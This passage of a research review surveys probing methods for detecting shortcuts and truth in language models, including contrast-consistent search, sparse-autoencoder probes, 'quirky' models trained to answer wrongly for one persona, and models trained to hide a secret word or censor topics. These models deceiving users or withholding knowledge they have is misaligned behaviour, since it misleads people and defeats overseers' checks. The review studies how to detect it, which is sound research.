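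Deletion works here because a short list of words conveys most of the information about gender. It wouldn't help with a cue that no word list captures, so the result is stronger evidence about this dataset than about SHIFT, as the critique points out. In an online discussion, Marks accepted that the result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. He argued that SHIFT still has its main benefit of letting people remove a known shortcut without labelled data that separates the shortcut from the intended feature.

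Another participant doubted that this problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. That objection is convincing for biographies, since those of male nurses are not hard to find. Marks gives a harder example, which is distinguishing a model that tells people what it believes is correct from one that tells them what they already believe. Data that separate the two may be difficult to collect, especially where people can't check the answers.

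### Why removing a gender probe's direction can backfire

A more common way to remove gender is to train a second probe to detect it and then delete that probe's direction from the activations. This cannot work when the data contain only male professors and female nurses, because the gender and occupation labels are identical, so the two probes would be too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that the method can also fail when the data include exceptions to this pattern and the activations contain a feature that predicts gender perfectly.

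A small example with two features shows how. The first feature is occupation, which is $+1$ for nurses and $-1$ for professors. The second is gender, which is positive for women and negative for men, and farther from zero when the biography makes gender more obvious. The table shows six kinds of biography before and after the deletion.

| Biography | Before (occupation, gender) | After |
|---|---|---|
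| Female nurse, gender faint | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse, gender obvious | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Male nurse, gender obvious | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Male professor, gender faint | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male professor, gender obvious | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Female professor, gender obvious | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

A gender probe with weights $(0, 1)$ ignores occupation and classifies every biography correctly with a margin of at least 1. The weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ also give every biography a margin of at least 1, but their squared length is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first probe. A max-margin probe therefore uses occupation and gender equally, even though occupation adds nothing to its accuracy. This happens because occupation helps with the biographies where gender is faint, and the exceptions still have a margin of at least 1.

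Deleting the probe direction $w$ replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Suppose an occupation classifier used only the first feature, so that it classified everyone correctly without using gender. After the deletion, it can no longer distinguish the female nurses from the male professors when gender is faint. When gender is obvious, it labels every man a nurse and every woman a professor. The deletion has made a fair classifier depend on gender, and gender can still be read from the second feature. A second round of probing and deletion would remove the only direction left, and with it all information about occupation.

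This result depends on where the male nurses and female professors lie. If gender were just as faint for some of them, at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, any weight on occupation would reduce their margins, and the best probe would use gender alone. Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes that the correlated feature gives the right answer for the examples closest to the ideal probe's boundary. It also assumes that the network is frozen and that the two properties occupy separate coordinates.

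Their experiments did not rely on these assumptions. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted concept, so the classifiers had no reason to rely on it and removing it should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, where the concept was the presence of negation words, repeatedly removing it reduced accuracy to chance whenever it was correlated with the label in the data used for removal. On two datasets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

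Stopping early was also unreliable. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words and ignore sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of the data used for removal. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Adversarial training, a common alternative, adjusts the network to try to prevent a probe from finding the concept. It reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, and made no significant difference on the tweets.

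Some researchers delete a concept and treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Kumar and colleagues show in experiments that accuracy can drop even if the model wasn't using the concept, because the deletion damages other features. They recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept.

SHIFT avoids this problem because it doesn't train a gender probe. The autoencoders learn their features from ordinary text, without occupation or gender labels. But an autoencoder feature could respond to both gender and occupation, and switching it off would then damage both. The autoencoders also left between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and SHIFT could not remove a cue in that remainder. In the nurse and professor test, gender accuracy was 52.0% after retraining, so little usable gender information was probably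 left.

### Sparse-autoencoder probes against ordinary probes

SHIFT relies on a person to choose the features. Researchers also hoped that using autoencoder features as inputs would be enough to make a probe more robust, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less able to pick up accidental cues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-9B.

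For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations, including ordinary logistic regression. To imitate how a developer would choose a probe, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured it on test data. They did this once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without.

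With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help with very few training examples or with unbalanced classes either. When some training labels were wrong, an autoencoder probe again showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

Eight of the datasets had shifted test sets, for example with the prompts translated into another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on these. This test is much smaller than the one over 113 datasets, but it bears most directly on whether probes generalise across environments.

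The researchers tested whether spurious features caused the drop in performance on shifted data. They had one language model describe the eight strongest features for a task and another rank them by relevance, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. On two tasks, going from eight features to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, which was small compared with the drop.

One of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows another reason for the drop. A single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English training distribution but only 0.64 after translation into French. Across translations of the phrase, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The feature was relevant to the task, so removing spurious features would not have fixed the probe.

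Weak baselines can also make autoencoder probes look better than they are. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use features from every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token, through a learned weighting.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result in a safety setting. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested whether they generalised out of distribution. The sparse autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which contributed to the team's decision to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

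Marks disagrees about what such comparisons show. He argues that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into meaningful features, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thinks a fairer test would let a person decide which features the probe may use, as in SHIFT. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against autoencoders, because it suggests that they failed to find the right concepts. Both points seem reasonable. The results are good evidence against using autoencoder features as a default input for probes, but they don't test a method in which a person removes a particular shortcut.

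### Finding a shortcut with named features

A feature that makes a worse classifier can still help someone notice a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that reached an AUROC of 0.82 on a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT text. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They looked at the texts and found that the generated ones more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A developer who knows this can remove the endings and retrain the probe.

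However, ordinary logistic regression revealed the same shortcut. The researchers ran that probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it gave its highest scores to punctuation. This check requires no autoencoder, so it's worth doing for any linear probe.

Autoencoder features still have two practical advantages. For some models, public databases already provide features with descriptions, which saves work. A sparse probe also lists its features separately, so a person can see several cues at once. The highest-scoring examples for an ordinary probe may show only the strongest cue. With a sparse probe, a person can also switch off one feature and keep the others, as in SHIFT.

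Automatic descriptions of features aren't always reliable. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone relying on that description might have removed a useful feature. Another feature, supposedly for strings of numbers, had an AUROC of 0.782 for telling whether a headline dated from Barack Obama's presidency. That looks like a shortcut, but this description could be wrong too. A developer could check by removing the numbers from the headlines and seeing whether the probe's scores change.

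## Finding truth without labels

Marks's example of a model that tells people what they already believe also points to a problem with labels. People who label statements as true or false will mark their own misconceptions as true. A probe trained on those labels can learn to detect what people believe rather than what is true, and a test with labels from the same people won't reveal the mistake.

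*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried to avoid this by training a probe without labels. A language model may output falsehoods because it imitates human text, or because human raters reward errors they don't notice. But information about what is true helps with many tasks, so the model's activations may still encode it.

### Contrast-consistent search

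The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. The probe reads the activations for each text and gives a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Nobody has to supply the answers, although *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that somebody still has to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

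The two texts differ most obviously in their last word. A probe that detected only "Yes" would give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every question, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes whatever the texts in each group have in common.

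They then train a linear probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, so it penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.1$, the loss is $0^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.01$. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.8$, so that the probe rates both answers as probably true, the loss is $0.7^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.13$.

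The values $p^+ = 0.1$ and $p^- = 0.9$ also give a loss of 0.01. The loss measures whether the two answers are opposite and confident, so swapping them doesn't change it. Burns and colleagues decided which end of the probe direction meant "true" by computing the test accuracy both ways and keeping the better one. That uses a little label information, though they also describe a way to decide without labels.

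They tested six language models on ten datasets. The table gives averages for five of the models, because the sixth had been trained on nine of the datasets. "Zero-shot" means asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Calibration moves the cut-off so that each answer comes up half the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
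|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the calibrated answers by four points and depended less on the wording of the prompt. It also transferred between tasks. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so they had learnt more than which answer was more common in one of them. But the gap between CCS and logistic regression shows that CCS missed much of the information a linear probe could extract.

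Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered wrongly. Most models were unaffected. For UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The models behaved much the same when the prefix contained correct answers, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy only by being unusual. The result therefore may not show that CCS finds the truth when a model's output is false, and Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie. The accuracy of CCS also depended on where it read the activations. In the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

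### Random words and Alice's opinion

The case for CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The loss is then

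$$\left(h - (1 - (1 - h))\right)^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0.$$

The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters. A second theorem, for a symmetrical version of the loss, shows that for any probe and any choice of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. This second probe replaces the original's $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ on every question whose answer should change.

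The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe can use only what the activations encode, and they may not encode the number of letters in a usable form. But given the theorems, a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. Which feature the probe finds depends on what the activations encode and what is easiest to learn from them, so this has to be tested by experiment.

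Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, for three methods that don't use labels: CCS, a method based on the top principal component, and one based on clustering. The last two methods instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

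To achieve this, a probe needs a direction that combines the word with the answer, for example one that is high for "Banana" with "positive" and for "Shed" with "negative". Detecting "Banana" alone would give a high loss, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and would raise $p^+$ and $p^-$ together. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain such a combined direction, and it was more prominent than the sentiment of the review.

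Real datasets don't contain random words like "banana", so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have found something simpler than Alice's beliefs, namely whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

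Their third experiment makes word matching a less likely explanation. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism. Alice had not yet given an opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly stayed correct.

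Farquhar and colleagues also showed that telling the model to interpret questions literally improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They argue that a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with Alice, because CCS can only work if the model evaluates whether the text is true, and the instruction may have made it do so.

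### A shortcut that no label supports

In the medical, bird and biography datasets, the shortcut predicted the labels in training, but "banana" predicted nothing about the reviews. A few labelled examples would have ruled it out, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. So a method without labels can avoid copying human errors and still learn a shortcut that supervised training would not have encouraged.

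The method based on principal components shows why, because it picks the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. If Alice's opinion changes the activations more than the sentiment does, the method picks the direction for her opinion. CCS has a different loss, but its predictions agreed with those of the principal-component method more often than their accuracies alone would explain. The two methods also scored within about a point of each other in the tests by Burns and colleagues. The consistency condition therefore seems to do little to separate truth from other prominent features. Whitening would not fix the principal-component method, because it leaves no top component to pick.

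*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends the normalisation step instead. It groups the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which should remove a feature like "Banana" as the original step removes "Yes". This works only if the clusters group the pairs by the unwanted feature and not by truth.

Farquhar and colleagues report that Burns has argued a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and identify the right one. They themselves expect many such features, because a model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

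In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on more realistic data. They also tested prompting methods and a probe trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. One test task was to choose the correct solution to a school maths problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement had a larger effect because it is the most prominent of the three features.

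Their political dataset is more worrying because nobody had added a cue to it. Each statement had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, nearly all the methods still matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception combined many principal components into one probe, which is close to Burns's idea of searching among several candidates. This did not work on comments from news sites, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness but the probes responded to toxicity at least as much.

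A prompt can't make the method find a concept that the model doesn't connect with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) showed this with a different method, which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. This second method did no better than guessing when the task was to choose the better of two poems and the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun.

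Canavan and colleagues explain that the normalisation step causes a separate problem when one answer is correct much more often than the other. Suppose some coordinate is 1 for true texts and -1 for false ones. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the average over the "Yes" texts is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of them, the average is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves the true "Yes" texts with a value of only 0.2. If "Yes" is correct for all of them, subtracting the average removes the difference between true and false texts entirely.

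The experiments only partly fit this account. Probes trained only on correct maths solutions did worse than probes trained on a balanced set, as expected, but probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well or better. Results were poorer on a more realistic task, ranking harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were harmless, no method without labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

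The researchers found all of these failures because they had labels for the test data. They also used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true". Someone who needs such a probe because no labels exist can do none of this. Canavan and colleagues warn that a bad probe could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

### Quirky models

One alternative is to use labels only where people can trust them and hope that the probe generalises to other cases. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice", but followed a rule that produces systematic errors if it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts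 a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In sentence inference, he answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation, the same cue that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As with the male professors and female nurses, the training labels fit two properties equally well. The correct answer to Alice's prompts is also the answer the model will give, whereas the two can differ on Bob's.

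They measured the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers,

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

All three values measure how well a probe ranks answers by truth. The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The score is about 0 for a probe that follows the model's output and about 1 for one that keeps tracking the truth.

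The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The table shows the results of the harder test for each type of probe.

| Probe | Labels in training | Share recovered |
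|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Yes | 72% |
| Difference in means | Yes | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 60% |
| CCS | No | 54% |
| Top principal component | No | 54% |
| Top principal component, trained on all prompts | No | 36% |
| CCS, trained on all prompts | No | 15% |

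A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activation of false examples to that of true ones. Linear discriminant analysis also accounts for how activations vary within each class.

The last two rows are the most damaging for methods without labels. CCS should have an advantage because it can train on cases people can't label, here Bob's prompts and the hard questions. Including them cut its share from 54% to 15%, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of the probe meant "true". This is probably because mixed data contain more features that CCS can pick up instead of truth. Varying the prompt style also hurt CCS. On one model, mixing at least ten prompt formats reduced its share from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought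 CCS back to 52%.

One advantage of CCS was that it rarely followed the model's output, so a CCS probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too. Probes trained with labels were less predictable. They tended to track the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers some switched to tracking what the model was about to answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, which requires no data from Bob.

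The best probe failed to recover a quarter of the gap. When the researchers trained a probe on correct labels in Bob's own prompts, it recovered 98% of it, so missing information doesn't explain the best probe's shortfall.

### Do quirky models resemble real ones?

The quirky models show that a probe can track the truth even when a model's answers are false, but their training makes this easier. Each model had to keep answering correctly for Alice, so it had to retain whatever it used to work out the right answer, and it could learn Bob's rule as an addition. A model that learnt the same error in every context would not have to retain this. Most of the models were also fine-tuned with a method that changes the weights very little. Full fine-tuning lowered the best probe's share from 76% to 69%, so the size of the change matters somewhat.

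Later studies trained models to hide specific information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. When the researchers converted the activations of its middle layers into word probabilities, the secret word "smile" stood out around layers 30 to 37. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares methods that read a secret-keeping model's activations with methods that only use prompts, such as making the model write the user's side of the conversation.

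Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, argue that models like these may be poor stand-ins, because behaviour that researchers implant can be narrow and unusually easy to detect. They instead studied Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers on these topics but sometimes give correct ones, which suggests that they have the knowledge. Over ten attempts at each of 90 questions, one model revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After fine-tuning on honesty examples unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73%.

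Their results support the worry about artificial models. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked in earlier studies of models with implanted secrets, but on both Qwen3 models it produced less honest text than ordinary questions did. A method's success on a model trained to misbehave is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model that withholds knowledge for other reasons.

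The simplest way to detect the false answers was to show a model its own response, presented as another model's, and ask whether it was correct. This was nearly as accurate as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated data also transferred to the censored answers. Self-classification depends on the model answering the second question honestly, as these models did, but a model that was deliberately hiding something might not. Burns and colleagues had this situation in mind when they tried to avoid relying on the model's output.

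## Supervised truth probes across topics, negation and tasks

In most comparisons so far, probes trained with labels detected truth better than contrast-consistent search, and people can supply reliable labels for simple facts. But such a probe is useful only if it also works on statements that nobody has labelled. That would be easiest if a language model represented truth along one direction, whatever the subject or wording. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether such a direction exists.

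### One direction for many topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they tested it on OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained the classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts or words specific to a topic. It classified the new statements accurately.

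Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a linear version of this result in the LLaMA-2 models. They used statements built from fixed templates, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Their other datasets contained statements with "not" or pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

They were particularly concerned that a probe could take the shortcut of detecting probable text instead of truth, since true statements are often more probable as text than false ones. For the city statements, the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text was 0.85. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for probable text would therefore tend to fail on negated statements.

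To decide where to probe, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced individual activation vectors with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far each swap moved the model towards answering TRUE. Swaps at the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect, so they took the activations for their probes from those positions.

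In the larger models, true and false statements separated along the top two principal components of each templated dataset. These directions often matched between datasets. However, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, grouped these statements by surface features such as the word "eighty".

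Marks and Tegmark report that probes trained on one dataset generalised to others, and that they could make a model treat false statements as true, and vice versa, by changing its activations. Difference-in-means probes generalised as well as the other probes, and their directions had more effect on the model's output. Logistic regression can miss the truth direction if another feature's direction is not at right angles to it, because the probe's direction tilts to cancel the interference. The difference in means avoids this when the other feature is unrelated to truth in the training data. But if a feature correlates with truth, the averages of the two classes also differ in that feature, so the difference in means includes it.

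Representing truth can help a model predict text, even when prediction is all it is trained to do. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so recognising that a text has been false so far helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later learnt to separate true from false linearly.

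### Why negation breaks a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30B and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed when the test statements contained "not". They also argue that, for conceptual reasons, these methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of accuracy of roughly 20%.

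Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation that keeps the general truth direction. They found that activations also vary along a second direction, on which the true and false sides are swapped for negated statements. In a small example of how this misleads a probe, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 when a statement mentions a city and its own country, and −2 when it mentions the wrong country, with or without the word "not".

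| Statement | General coordinate | Polarity-sensitive coordinate | Score of a probe trained on affirmatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

If the training set has only affirmative statements, each coordinate predicts the label perfectly. The difference in means is $(1,2)-(-1,-2)=(2,4)$, which points the same way as $(1,2)$, and a max-margin probe picks that direction too. This direction gives the polarity-sensitive coordinate twice the weight of the general one, so the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong.

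The result depends on the size of the second coordinate. If it is $s$ instead of 2, the probe direction is $(1,s)$, and a negated statement scores $1-s^2$ if true and $-(1-s^2)$ if false. The probe therefore transfers to negated statements when $s$ is below 1, cannot separate true from false when $s$ equals 1, and scores false ones above true ones when $s$ is larger. Adding negated statements to the training set makes the probe work on them for any $s$, because the second coordinate then averages zero in both classes and the difference in means points along the first coordinate.

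Bürger and colleagues' probe uses training labels for both truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe its three steps in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Linear regression finds a direction for truth, logistic regression finds one that predicts polarity, and a final classifier combines the projections onto both. The polarity projection in effect lets the cut-off differ between affirmative and negated statements.

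In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how the balance between the two directions changes with depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%, close to the ratio in the example. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions accounted for about a third each. From layer 16 the general direction dominated, and in the middle layers the probe transferred well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property.

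Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure to generalise more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so some of this transfer may be weak.

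For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12 or 13, close to the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have worked better. Failed transfer also doesn't show that a general direction is missing, since the general coordinate in the worked example separates all four statements perfectly.

### From statements to the model's own answers

Researchers supplied the statements in these experiments. But developers often want to know whether an answer the model wrote is correct, and the evidence for a shared direction is weaker for such answers.

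In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect a model's errors on one task and tested them on others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5. This could reflect a general truth direction, but the transferred probes may have detected little more than the model's confidence. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own output also help to predict errors, and when the researchers subtracted the performance of a method based on these probabilities, most datasets showed little or no meaningful transfer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness. Transfer between trivia questions and maths worked better in one direction than in the other, and this remained unexplained.

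Azizian and colleagues used seven question datasets and three models, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and they trained logistic regression probes on the activations at the end of the answers. Probes transferred among three datasets that test recall of facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but those for biology questions and for two sets of maths problems did not transfer to other datasets.

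Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Sparse probes use only some of the activation coordinates, and for most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the chosen coordinates overlapped.

A single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, so one direction can serve all of them. But adding up the seven separate probe directions worked about as well, which suggests that the joint probe combined distinct directions rather than finding a common one. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever dataset they held out. Even the best weighted combination of the six probe directions, fitted with labels from the seventh dataset, did worse than a probe trained on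 that dataset.

This makes it hard to choose a safe cut-off for a new task. The researchers wanted a probe trained on six tasks to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. They compared the default cut-off with two forms of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that controls the error rate.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
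|---|---|---|---|
| Default cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Version designed for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the last version stayed reliably below 30%, and it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. When a probe ranks the answers badly, a stricter cut-off doesn't improve the ranking.

Bao and colleagues got better results by training probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, about all six topics. On statements joined by "and" or "or", every probe scored above chance, though "or" was harder for three topics. The probes also worked on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, and on MMLU, wrong answers in some of the examples made almost no difference. The probes evidently responded to the final answer and not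 to how truthful the whole prompt was. They generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

They then used a probe to filter the model's answers to TriviaQA questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55% among all answers to 64% among the accepted ones. These figures imply that about 80% of the rejected answers were wrong, but that the probe rejected only about 35% of all the wrong answers. The probe is therefore useful for filtering but far from a reliable test of truth.

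The two groups disagree partly because they set different standards. Bao and colleagues asked whether transfer beat chance, while Azizian and colleagues compared it with a probe trained on the target task. Their training data also differed. Statements whose form and topic the researchers deliberately vary may give a probe fewer task-specific cues than answers to one kind of question. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Training on six tasks may not have been enough for robust transfer.

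### New wording, instructions and harder problems

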